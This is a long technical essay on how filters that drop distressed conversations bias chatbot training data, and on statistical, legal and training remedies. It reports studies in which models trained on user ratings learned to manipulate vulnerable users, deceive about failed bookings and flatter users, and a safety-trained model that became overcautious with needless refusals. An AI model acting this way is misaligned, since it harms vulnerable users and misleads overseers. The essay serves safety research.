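The developer knows everything here except the crisis rate among the removed conversations, which must lie between 0 and 1. As Manski (2003) shows in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, the overall rate must then lie between

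P(crisis | kept) × P(kept) and P(crisis | kept) × P(kept) + P(removed).

In the example, the lower limit is 1/3 × 0.75 = 25% and the upper limit is 25% + 25% = 50%. The true rate equals the upper limit because everyone the filter removed was in crisis.

Bounds can also prevent false conclusions. In the filtered data, 17% of the people who got a safety question were in crisis, compared with 44% of those who didn't. A developer who knows how many conversations of each type the filter removed can calculate that the true rates lie between 10% and 50% for the first group and between 40% and 50% for the second. The ranges overlap, so the developer can't conclude that people who got the question were at lower risk.

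The bounds get much wider if the developer doesn't log the opening messages of removed conversations. Suppose the 1,000 messages are part of a million conversations from which the filter removed 11,185. Any number of the removed conversations could have started with the ambiguous message. By Manski's formula for entirely missing records, the crisis rate for that message could be anywhere from 2% to 96%. This is a strong reason to log the type of opening message.

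The developer can narrow the range by making assumptions. If it assumes that removed users were at least as likely to be in crisis as the remaining ones, the range becomes 33% to 50%. If it assumes that they were equally likely, the answer is 33%, which is wrong, and the developer can't detect the mistake from the filtered data. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

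Better records can also narrow the range. Jiang and Ding (2018), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, note that worst-case bounds are often too wide to be informative. They narrow the bounds by using the type of missing data, and apply the method to HIV prevalence in Malawi. For a wellbeing filter, the type could be the rule that removed the conversation. If an explicit statement of suicidal intent triggered 150 of the 250 removals, and the developer accepts all 150 as crises, the range is 40% to 50%.

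Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that exact figures, which many researchers prefer to ranges, often rest on assumptions nobody can defend. He also argues that a decision maker can choose sensibly without settling on an exact figure. His example is the choice between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively, which depends on weighing the harm of the illness against the side effects of treatment.

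The same reasoning applies to asking about safety. Suppose clinicians consider a missed crisis ten times as bad as a needless question. Then asking is worthwhile if the chance of a crisis is above 1/11, or about 9%. The whole range from 25% to 50% is above that, so the assistant should ask, and the developer doesn't need a more exact estimate.

For all million conversations, the range is 0.03% to 1.15%, so asking everyone would be a mistake. But if clinicians considered a missed crisis 200 times as bad as a needless question, the cutoff would be about 0.5%, which is within that range. The developer would then need better data to decide whether to ask everyone.

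All these bounds account for missing conversations, but they assume that the labels on the remaining ones are correct. If reviewers mark the 250 remaining people in crisis as fine, the calculated range becomes 0% to 25%, which excludes the true rate of 50%.

### Weight a sample of the removed conversations

An audit sample gives the developer evidence about the removed conversations, so it doesn't have to guess what they were like. Manski, in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, notes that richer data can ease the trade-off between strong conclusions and credible ones. If the developer has permission to review the 250 removed conversations, it can draw 25 at random and give each a weight of 10. The 750 conversations that weren't removed keep a weight of 1.

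On average, 20 of the 25 will contain a safety question, and all 25 will come from people in crisis.

| | Remaining | Audit sample, weighted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 750 | 25 × 10 = 250 | 1,000 |
| In crisis | 250 | 25 × 10 = 250 | 500 |
| Reply asks about safety | 300 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 500 |
| Reply asks and user discloses | 0 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 200 |

Both rates return to 50%, and asking again leads to a disclosure 40% of the time. If the developer rewards replies after which the user keeps talking, weighting also restores the advantage the safety question lost through filtering.

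This works because the developer has raised the chance of keeping a disclosure from zero to one in ten. Keeping a random tenth of flagged conversations would have the same effect on the data.

The sample is subject to chance, though. If it happens to contain 18 safety questions instead of 20, the estimated share of replies that ask drops to 48%. The next table shows how the size of the audit affects this error. The last column gives the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², the number of equally weighted conversations that would give a similarly precise estimate.

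| Conversations reviewed | Weight of each | Estimated share that asks, 95% range | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 44–56% | 143 |
| 25 | 10 | 46–54% | 308 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 48–52% | 727 |
| 250 | 1 | 50% | 1,000 |

With 25 reviewed conversations, the developer has 775 in total, but the uneven weights make them worth only about 308 equally weighted ones. A few conversations with very large weights can dominate the training. If one of the 25 contains a typing error or an odd joke, its weight of 10 makes it count as much as ten ordinary conversations.

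Mai and colleagues mention that large weights can make estimates inaccurate, and that some researchers instead train against a worst-case difference between the training data and reality. Capping the weights is simpler. With a cap of 5, the crisis rate in the example comes to 43% and the share of replies that ask to 46%. Both estimates are slightly off, but the effective sample size rises to 557.

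Large weights also raise a privacy problem, because a weight of 10 is much like training on ten copies of the same conversation. When OpenAI tested an early version of DALL·E 2 on 50,000 prompts from its training data, the model reproduced a few hundred training images, all of which had many near-duplicates in the data. OpenAI removed the near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the data set, and found no more copying in the same test. A large weight on one person's disclosure could likewise make an assistant more likely to repeat parts of it to a stranger.

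The developer can avoid this by not training on the audited messages. It can instead use them to estimate how often safety questions lead to disclosures, then use that estimate to correct a reward or decide which examples to write.

In the larger example, with a million conversations and 11,185 removals, auditing 400 of the removed conversations would give each one a weight of about 28. The true crisis rate is 0.15%, and the estimate would typically fall between 0.12% and 0.18%. That range is much narrower than the bounds of 0.03% to 1.15%, but the estimate again assumes that the developer knows about the 300 crises the filter missed, which an audit of removed conversations can't reveal.

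### How lenders learn about rejected applicants

Lenders have a similar problem with credit scoring. They want to predict who will repay a loan, but they see repayment only for the applicants they accepted. A new scoring model trained only on those customers may learn little about the people they rejected using the previous model. Lenders call the attempt to fill this gap *reject inference*.

Suppose a lender accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of them default. The default rate among customers is 5%, but the rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%, because nobody knows how many of the other 300 would have defaulted. To narrow that range, the lender could give loans to 30 of the 300 at random. Each of the 30 represents ten rejected applicants, so if six default, the estimated rate for all applicants is (35 + 60) / 1,000 = 9.5%, with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 14%.

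The lender loses money on six bad loans to get this information. It can buy some of the information for less from credit bureaus, whose records show how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, but not everyone it turns down borrows elsewhere. A developer with a wellbeing filter can get the equivalent information more easily, since the removed conversations have already taken place and may still be in storage. Reviewing them takes time and intrudes on users' privacy.

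The lender still has the rejected applicants' forms, with their incomes and debts, so it can at least see how they differ from its customers. A developer that has deleted the conversations it filtered out can't make that comparison.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed correcting for missing records by modelling how they went missing. He described the method in a working paper, *Sample Bias As A Specification Error* (1977), and published it in *Econometrica* in 1979. A typical use is the study of women's wages, which economists see only for women who work. Those women may differ from women who don't in ways that also affect their pay.

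A selection model has two equations, given here in the notation of the wellbeing example. The first determines whether a record stays in the data, and the second determines the outcome:

S* = γ′z + u, and the record stays if S* is at least 0

Y* = β′x + ε.

Here z contains the variables that affect selection, and x those that affect the outcome, such as the user's level of risk. The terms u and ε stand for everything the analyst hasn't recorded. Heckman's model assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, where u has a standard deviation of 1 and ε has a standard deviation of σ. The average outcome among the remaining records is then

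E[Y* | x, z, kept] = β′x + ρσ × λ(γ′z), where λ(t) = φ(t) / Φ(t).

φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The last term is the correction. λ is about 0.2 for records with a 90% chance of being kept, 0.8 at 50% and 1.8 at 10%, so the correction grows as selection gets harsher. With a wellbeing filter, ρ would probably be negative, because whatever makes someone's risk higher than their message suggests also makes the filter more likely to remove the conversation. The remaining data would then understate the risk.

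The analyst first estimates each record's chance of being kept, uses it to calculate λ, and then adds λ to the outcome equation as an extra variable. The analyst could also estimate the selection and outcome equations at the same time. *Sample Selection Models in R* (Toomet and Henningsen, 2008) notes that in 1976 joint estimation cost $700 in computer time, compared with $15 for the two-step version.

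To estimate the correction reliably, the analyst needs a variable in z that affects selection but doesn't directly affect the outcome. For example, Toomet and Henningsen reanalyse a classic data set on women's wages. They use whether a woman has children to help predict whether she works, but leave it out of the wage equation.

Toomet and Henningsen ran simulations without such a variable. They generated 500 records with a true intercept of 0 and a true slope of 1, and 328 records remained after selection.

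| Simulation | Estimated intercept | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| With a variable that affects only selection | 0.00 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.16 |
| Without one | −0.55 ± 0.56 | 1.40 ± 0.45 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. They are three to four times as large without the extra variable, because the model then has to rely entirely on the assumed normal distribution. The results can be worse when that assumption is false. In a simulation of a related model with two outcomes and non-normal errors, one intercept was estimated at −0.71 with a standard error of only 0.04, although the true value was 0 and the simulation included a variable that affected only selection.

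In the 1,000-message example, everyone sent the same message. If the developer records only the message, λ is the same for every conversation and the model can't separate its effect from the intercept. The developer needs a variable that changes the chance of removal but is unrelated to the person's state of mind.

Most candidates fail this test. The time of day, the user's language and the length of the conversation may affect the filter, but they may also be related to distress. An update to the filter on a known date is a little better, though the users or the assistant may have changed around the same time.

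A random change in the filter's threshold would work. Suppose the developer randomly assigns half of the 1,000 conversations to the usual filter and half to a more lenient one. Each half includes 250 people in crisis, of whom 125 disclose it. The usual filter removes all 125 disclosures and keeps 375 conversations. The lenient filter removes only the 50 most explicit disclosures and keeps 450.

| Filter | Kept | In crisis among those kept | Crisis rate |
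|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 375 of 500 | 125 | 33% |
| Lenient | 450 of 500 | 200 | 44% |

The lenient filter keeps 75 more conversations, all from people in crisis. If the 50 it still removes are also from people in crisis, the true rate is 250 / 500 = 50%. A selection model uses the normal distribution to extrapolate to those 50. Without a model, we can still conclude from the lenient half alone that the rate is between 40% and 50%.

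The random change must apply only to the training data. If the same classifier also controls crisis banners or safer replies, a more lenient threshold there could put people at risk.

The more lenient the second filter is, the less the model has to extrapolate. In another simulation by Toomet and Henningsen, some records had almost no chance of removal, and the estimated slope was 0.95 with a standard error of 0.05, even without a variable that affected only selection. If the developer leaves a small random group entirely unfiltered, it doesn't need a selection model. Reviewing a random sample of removed conversations gives the same information. Heckman's model is therefore most useful for losses that the developer doesn't control, such as chats that users delete.

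### Classifiers for missing labels

Heckman's correction is for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as wages, and doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone is in crisis. Mai and colleagues started from a method by the economist William Greene for yes-or-no outcomes, which models the label and the selection together. They found that it barely helped, because records without a label had no direct effect on the part of the model that makes predictions.

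Their own method, BiasCorr, adds those records back to the training data. It trains one model to estimate each record's chance of having a label and another to predict the missing labels. The final classifier learns from both the real and the predicted labels.

They tested it on three public data sets. The first was used to predict whether people in a 1994 US census file worked for the government or a private employer. The second and third covered German borrowers' credit risk and the use of benzodiazepines, a type of sedative. The researchers hid some of the labels themselves. In the census data, for example, they hid the labels of everyone with 12 years of education or less, about 75% of the training set. The table shows accuracy on test data.

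| Method | Census | Credit | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels available | 86.6% | 72.7% | 69.1% |
| Labelled records only | 62.4% | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| Greene's method | 62.9% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| BiasCorr, labels guessed by logistic regression | 70.1% | 71.6% | 69.2% |
| BiasCorr, labels guessed by a neural network | 85.7% | 71.3% | 67.4% |

On all three data sets, BiasCorr beat both Greene's method and training on only the labelled records. The gain on the census data was large, but much of it came from using a neural network to guess the labels. On the other two, BiasCorr beat training on only the labelled records by about 0.5 to 2.5 points. The researchers also chose which labels to hide using a recorded feature, such as education, so the experiment doesn't really show how well the method works when labels are missing because of their own values.

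BiasCorr would fail on the 1,000 messages. It labels a user as in crisis only if the model trained on the remaining data estimates the chance at above 50%. That model would estimate 33% for every user, or either 17% or 44% if it also used the assistant's reply. BiasCorr would therefore label all 250 removed users as not in crisis, although all of them were.

*not-MIWAE* (Ipsen, Mattei and Frellsen, 2020) makes better use of what the developer knows. It trains one neural network to model the data and another part of the system to model which values go missing. On measurements of banknotes, a standard method that ignored why values were missing filled them in with an error of 1.39. A simple version of *not-MIWAE* reduced the error to 1.25 without any information about the rule that determined which values were missing, and to 0.57 when it included the fact that the rule depended on each value's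 own size. The developer of a wellbeing filter knows its rule, which should help. But *not-MIWAE* fills gaps in partly visible records, and a wellbeing filter removes the whole conversation.

*Inference with Imputed Data* argues that no single method solves every missing-data problem, because what one can learn depends on which assumptions are credible. A guessed label can look just like a real one in a data set, so developers should mark which labels came from a person and which from a model.

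### What remains to test in language models

These experiments used tables of data, product ratings and images, so they don't show whether weights or selection models would improve a language model's replies to people in distress. DALL·E 2 is the closest precedent because it also generates content, but OpenAI was correcting how often people appeared in pictures. A reply to someone in crisis also has to be good, and weights can only change how often the model sees existing replies. If the assistant asked about safety clumsily in those replies, a larger weight would train the model to ask that way more often.

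The effect of weighting probably also depends on the type of training. A large network may fit most of its examples closely whatever their weights. Weights should matter more when the same message has several different replies in the data, as in the 1,000-message example, because the model can't reproduce all of them. In a pipeline like Meta's, weighting would change the mix of messages but not the newly generated replies. The developer would have to correct the reward models that choose those replies.

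A developer can test this by training two more versions of the assistant alongside the filtered and unfiltered ones. The first uses the filtered conversations with weights based on the message and reply. The second also uses the weighted audit sample. If the first does as well as the unfiltered version on indirect messages, counting safety questions is enough. If only the second does, the assistant needs to learn from actual disclosures.

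## Use distressed conversations in training safely and lawfully

Before correcting for missing conversations, a developer should ask whether to train on them at all. The case for leaving them out is strong. The assistant may have replied badly, users may have rewarded it for the wrong things, and the messages are extremely private. Removing these conversations also barely shrinks the training data.

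These objections apply to different parts of the stored conversation:

| Part | Reason to remove it | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's reply | It may be harmful, and imitation would copy it | Good replies, including safety questions that worked |
| The user's rating or reaction | It may reward validation | Very little |
| The user's message | It is private, and the model may memorise it | Examples of how people in distress write |

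A wellbeing filter removes all three parts together. Most of the alternatives keep one part and discard or replace the others.

### Bad replies and grateful users

Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of Anthropic's multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, which were harder than everyday use. A new model trained to imitate all those replies would also learn from the other 44%. The best general moderation system in Kim and colleagues' test missed about two thirds of the bad replies, so a developer can't easily pick them out. Removing the whole conversation is crude, but it keeps the bad replies out of training.

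User ratings can make things worse, as they probably did in April 2025, when an update that rewarded thumbs-up clicks made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the users who tried it liked it. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It now says it will treat such behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

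*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Users preferred the sycophantic replies, although these made them less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for well-being, explains that if ratings reward affirmation, a model can learn to treat comforting someone and endorsing their beliefs as the same thing. This is dangerous in a crisis because a frightened user who suspects a conspiracy then gets confirmation when they need a more ordinary explanation.

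A model trained on user approval can also learn empty habits. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained partly to attract "Love" reactions. The model began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" because messages with such phrases had often earned that reaction. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% under the most aggressive training. A warm goodbye that is harmless after a chat about recipes could end a conversation with a suicidal person too early.

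### Training can single out vulnerable users

The most worrying evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). They repeatedly trained a safety-trained, eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that supported the plan. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them.

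The researchers then made only 2% of the users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. An average over all users would also hide the problem, much as it would hide the harm caused by a wellbeing filter. But the simulated users approved of harmful replies by design, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people in distress would approve of them.

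Williams and colleagues also tested using another language model to filter out conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm but didn't reliably prevent it. In the therapy setting, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In a travel-booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

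These results are a stronger reason to discard the ratings than to discard the conversations. If the developer removes conversations with obvious crises but still rewards approval, the model can learn to seek approval from people whose distress the filter missed. Nie and colleagues judged their predictions of user approval unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. A developer could omit the ratings for conversations that may involve distress.

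Adding ordinary safety data didn't solve the problem either. Williams and colleagues mixed in publicly available safety data sets, up to 75% of the training data, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. The model did score better on safety tests, so a developer could easily have believed the problem was gone.

### Private details survive scrubbing

Language models can memorise parts of their training data, and larger models tend to memorise more, according to the review *Guardians of Trust* by Baidal, Derner and Oliver (2025). An attacker may be able to extract the memorised text, or find out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. If that set consists of mental health conversations, knowing that someone's data was in it is enough to reveal that they had such a conversation.

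Removing names isn't enough to protect users' privacy. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, examined WildChat conversations after the dataset's creators had run software to remove personal details. A second detector flagged identifying information in more than 70% of user queries. This figure overstates the problem, because the detector counted things like organisation names and sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. But almost 15% of queries mentioned sensitive topics that such detectors don't look for, such as drug use and sexual preferences.

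A suicidal message can identify someone without containing a name. Any neighbour would know who wrote "I'm the only midwife on the island and I lost a baby on Tuesday." Removing the job, the place and the event would protect her but also remove the reason for her distress. A clinician could instead write a new message about a different job and a different loss.

Baidal and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. They note that current versions tend to reduce performance. The loss may be particularly large for distressed conversations, because limiting the influence of single records also makes it harder to learn from rare ones.

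### What the law allows

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, and a message about suicidal thoughts will usually count as health data. For a chatbot developer, the most relevant exception is explicit consent to a specific purpose. A company can process some other personal data on the basis of its "legitimate interest", but a legitimate interest alone doesn't satisfy Article 9.

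On October 21, 2026, EU member states agreed on a negotiating position for changing the GDPR, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Under that position, the GDPR would state that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides must then agree before the change can become law.

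White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also wants to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that replacing names takes a conversation outside the GDPR. The privacy group noyb opposes the Council's position, saying it creates massive loopholes for AI.

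The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, also included a limited exemption for sensitive data left in AI training sets by accident. To qualify, developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they found. If a rule like this becomes law, European developers will have a legal reason to run something like a wellbeing filter.

Article 10(5) of the 2024 version of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A developer could argue that a wellbeing filter creates this sort of bias. But a general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system under the Act, and synthetic conversations might well be enough.

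The EU has since amended the Act. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and Cornelißen notes that the changes have applied since July. The Commission had proposed extending the bias allowance beyond high-risk systems, so a developer should check the amended wording before relying on the allowance.

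The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, mainly covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it rarely applies to a general chatbot. Some states go further, such as Washington, whose My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers mental health information held by ordinary companies. The act requires consent to collect this information for anything beyond what is necessary to provide the service the person asked for. Replying to a user's message is clearly part of that service, but using the message to train a later model probably isn't. Other states have different rules, so the developer needs to check the law wherever its users live.

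### What a person in crisis has agreed to

A user's permission to "improve the model" can be valid under a company's terms and still cover conversations the user didn't expect it to. When Anthropic introduced its training setting in August 2025, it told users that their chats would help improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and make its detection of harmful content more accurate. The announcement didn't mention mental health. Existing users had until October 8 to choose, and their choice applied to new and resumed chats. Someone who agreed with coding in mind could write about suicide six months later, and the same permission would apply.

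Baidal and colleagues point out that many users also assume their chats are temporary. Companies treat these conversations as unusually private in other contexts. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

A better approach is to ask users separately, in the privacy settings, whether the developer may use their conversations about mental health to train the assistant to respond to people in distress. The setting should be off by default, and the developer shouldn't ask during a crisis, when a person may agree to anything or feel watched. It also shouldn't ask only the people whose chats it has flagged, because they could infer from the question that they had been flagged.

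Separate consent makes the data lawful and fair to use, but it creates its own selection problem. People who have recovered may be more willing to agree than people who are still unwell, ashamed or suspicious. The data would then include too many conversations that ended well.

### Replace the assistant's reply

The most direct alternative to removing a conversation is to keep the user's message and replace the assistant's reply with one from a clinician. The model then learns from how a real person in distress writes, without learning to repeat the mistake in the original reply.

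OpenAI reported doing something close to this in 2025, with support from more than 170 clinicians. They came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts, while others rated replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, which it used for training and measurement. It estimated that the updated model's undesired replies on self-harm and suicide fell by 65% in real use. It made other changes too, so we can't credit the clinicians' replies with the whole improvement. OpenAI doesn't report how many replies the clinicians wrote or whether the prompts came from users.

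Clinicians are expensive, and they often disagree about what a good reply is. If one always asks about suicide and another rarely does, the model learns a mixture of the two habits. A second clinician should therefore review each reply, and the team should agree on rules for common cases.

Replacing a reply also makes the rest of the conversation useless as training data, because the user's next message responded to the old reply. The developer has to end the conversation there or write a new continuation. Training only on short exchanges would be a mistake, because OpenAI had found by August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. By October, it reported over 95% reliability on difficult long conversations based on real situations, so developers can at least partly fix this weakness.

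### Keep the conversation as context

The developer can keep a long conversation, including its bad replies, and train the model only on a good final reply. This is called *masking*. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss adds up how badly the model predicted each word of the replies. With masking, it is

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is a word or word fragment and p is the probability the model gave it. The mask mₜ is 1 for the approved reply and 0 for everything before it. The model reads the earlier messages but gets no reward for reproducing them.

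The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, an American AI company, trained its open-weight model Beam using conversations in which the assistant had already given harmful answers. A model rewrote the last reply in each conversation, and Reflection trained Beam only on that reply. This could teach Beam to respond well even after harmful replies, which matters to a user who has spent an hour with an assistant that agreed they were worthless.

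Masking bad replies works only if someone also supplies a good final reply, because masking alone doesn't teach the model what it should have done. If the developer misses a bad reply, it stays in the loss, so it is safer to mask every reply by default and unmask only approved ones.

Masking the user's messages reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it. The model isn't trained to produce the user's words, but an approved reply that begins "I'm so sorry about your brother's overdose" still trains it on the private fact. Reviewers should therefore check the replies for personal details as carefully as the messages.

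### Label bad replies as examples to avoid

The developer can also use a bad reply as a negative example in preference training by pairing it with a clinician's reply. For instance, the bad reply might offer sleep tips where the clinician's reply asks about suicide.

Williams and colleagues kept the conversations their filter had flagged and used them as negative examples, without pairing them with better replies. This sometimes helped, but no filtering method was clearly best, and the benefits of negative examples and a stricter filter weren't additive when combined.

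A negative example shows a model one reply to avoid but not which reply to give instead. A model penalized for giving sleep tips might ask a good question, recite a hotline number or refuse to talk. The developer should therefore always supply a better reply, and choose pairs that differ in the quality being taught. If every good reply is long and every bad one is short, the model may just learn to write longer replies.

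### Write synthetic cases

Invented conversations avoid most of the privacy and consent problems. They also let the developer choose the mix of users, such as one person who is sad but safe for every person at risk.

Reflection built its safety data in rounds. In each round, it trained a model, searched for prompts that made the model either answer harmfully or refuse needlessly, and added those prompts to the next round's data. To produce the replies, it gave a model its written safety policy and sampled several answers. A judge model discarded the bad ones, and another model rewrote the reasoning in the rest so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection then trained Beam to apply the policy's principles without seeing its text.

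A developer could do the same with a protocol written by clinicians. *Risk and Refusal* found that putting such a protocol in the prompt improved replies. Training on those replies might make the improvement permanent, though the study didn't test this.

The main danger is that the cases will be too neat, as simulated users' messages often are. Reflection started its general conversations from heavily filtered WildChat prompts and kept at most three identical prompts from each cluster. That limit makes sense for repetitive requests, but a developer needs cases in which many different people say "I can't do this anymore." Clinicians can write these cases from the features they noted in the audit sample. They should also read a random selection of the finished cases, because a judge model that misses veiled distress will approve replies that miss it too.

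### Train a separate safety model and merge it

Safety training can conflict with other training, so a developer can train two models and combine them. Reflection trained one copy of Beam on coding and reasoning, and another on safety, accuracy and conversation. It then trained a third model, the student, to imitate both. The student wrote its own replies, and one of the two teachers scored each possible next word. If p(v) is the probability the student gives to word v and q(v) is the teacher's, the student learns to reduce

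D = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over all possible words v.

D is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probability to every word, and it is large when the student assigns high probability to words that the teacher rates as unlikely. Because the student writes the replies, training corrects it in situations that its own replies create.

The safety teacher always gave the scores for safety prompts and general conversation. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of this teacher's fine-tuning examples and 5% of its reinforcement learning data. The table shows the relative changes on Reflection's own safety tests.

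| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning of the safety teacher | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Merging | −4.4% | +9.9% |

The safety teacher became too cautious. Merging undid most of that but also lost about half of the safety gain. If each change is relative to the stage before, the final model handled about 3.5% more harmful requests correctly than after fine-tuning and answered about 1.6% fewer harmless ones, which is a good trade overall.

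Reflection also looked for a failure it calls "split-braining", in which the merged model behaves like one teacher or the other depending on the style of the prompt. Reasoning held up well in conversational prompts, but models sometimes didn't respond to small changes to a prompt and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the safety teacher. Veiled distress is a weak cue. For example, someone debugging code at 3 a.m. might add "not that it matters, I won't be around to maintain it". Because the coding teacher supervised all the coding prompts, a merged model might fix the bug and not respond to the remark. Anyone who merges models should test this case, which Reflection didn't do.

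Penalising unnecessary questions could accidentally teach a model not to ask safety questions. According to the Beam report, training on tasks that required follow-up questions made the model ask unnecessary ones elsewhere, so Reflection penalised those. The penalty worked, but a judge that can't recognise veiled distress might class "Are you thinking about suicide?" as unnecessary. Developers who use such a penalty should exempt safety questions.

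We can't tell from Beam's test scores how well it treats people in distress. It refused or redirected 86.9% of harmful requests about self-harm and suicide. But the tests count a reply to a harmful request as a failure if it only asks for clarification, so asking the user directly about their safety might count as a failure. Beam also answered only 70.8% of sensitive but permissible requests across all subjects.

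Reflection's analysis of reinforcement learning is useful whichever method a developer chooses. Let π be the share of replies that show some behaviour, and g how much better than the alternatives the reward model scores it. The log-odds of the behaviour then grow at a rate proportional to

g × π × (1 − π).

π(1 − π) is 0.25 when half of the replies ask about safety but only about 0.01 when 1% do, so the habit grows about 25 times more slowly with the same reward. A developer should therefore teach the behaviour with written examples before reinforcement learning starts. Otherwise the model may ask about safety too rarely for the reward to strengthen the habit.

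### Use removed chats only for classifiers and tests

The most cautious option is to keep removed chats out of the assistant's training and use them to improve the distress classifier and write better tests. A classifier can also memorise its training data, but it outputs a label instead of text, so it is much less likely to repeat someone's secrets. The developer still needs a legal basis, because reviewing or classifying health data also counts as processing it.

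Companies already learn indirectly from sensitive conversations. OpenAI uses data from real conversations to measure risks. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company can update its reward models or change the deployed model's instructions when its detection systems flag harmful outputs. Anthropic also works with ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, and passes what it learns to the training team, partly so that Claude doesn't simply refuse to engage.

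A better classifier removes more distressed conversations from the training data, and the assistant doesn't improve unless the lessons from those conversations reach it another way. Developers should therefore write new training examples for each test failure. They must keep the test cases out of training, or the next score will reflect memorization.

| Option | Main benefit | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
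| Replace the reply | Real messages with good replies | Costly, private, and limited to one turn unless someone writes more |
| Mask earlier replies | Teaches recovery in long conversations | Needs a good final reply, which may repeat private facts |
| Label bad replies | Targets known mistakes | May produce a different mistake |
| Write synthetic cases | Few privacy problems, controlled proportions | Cases may be too explicit and tidy |
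| Merge a safety model | Separates safety from other training | May miss weak cues and lose some safety |
| Classifiers and tests only | Keeps private text out of the assistant | Improves the assistant only if someone acts on the results |

### A choice for a small developer

Suppose a company with an open model of eight billion parameters collects 100,000 conversations a month. At the rates used earlier, 150 come from people in crisis. The filter removes 120 of those and about 1,000 other conversations. The company can pay for 100 hours of clinicians' time.

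It should keep the filter and train on written cases. With so few crisis conversations, the privacy risk and legal work of using real ones would be hard to justify. The clinicians could divide their time like this:

| Task | Time each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Write 300 cases with replies | 12 minutes | 60 hours |
| Have a second clinician review all 300 | 4 minutes | 20 hours |
| Read 400 removed conversations, with permission | 3 minutes | 20 hours |

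They should first read the removed conversations to learn what to write about. About 43 of the 400 will be true crises. If many of the others concern bereavement, the company can loosen the rule that removed them and recover the ordinary conversations without writing new ones.

Half of the 300 cases should be about people who are sad but safe. This matters more for a small model, which may be more prone to needless refusals. When Reflection enlarged its safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data, needless refusals fell by almost half. The company should include these cases in every round to prevent forgetting, ignore user ratings on emotional conversations, and keep a separate set of cases for testing. It doesn't need to train and merge two models.

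### A choice for a large developer

A company with 100 million conversations a month has 150,000 from people in crisis, and the same filter removes 120,000 of them. If 2% of the removed conversations come from people who have turned on the separate mental health setting, that is 2,400 conversations, enough for a serious experiment.

The company could draw 2,000 of these at random and have clinicians change the identifying details, write a new final reply and review one another's work. At 30 minutes each, this would take 1,000 hours, or $150,000 at $150 an hour. The company would train a safety model on the results, excluding everything before the new reply from the training loss. Where the old reply was bad, it would also use the old and new replies as a pair for preference training. It would then merge the safety model with its main model and test the result on distress that appears during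 coding and other unrelated work.

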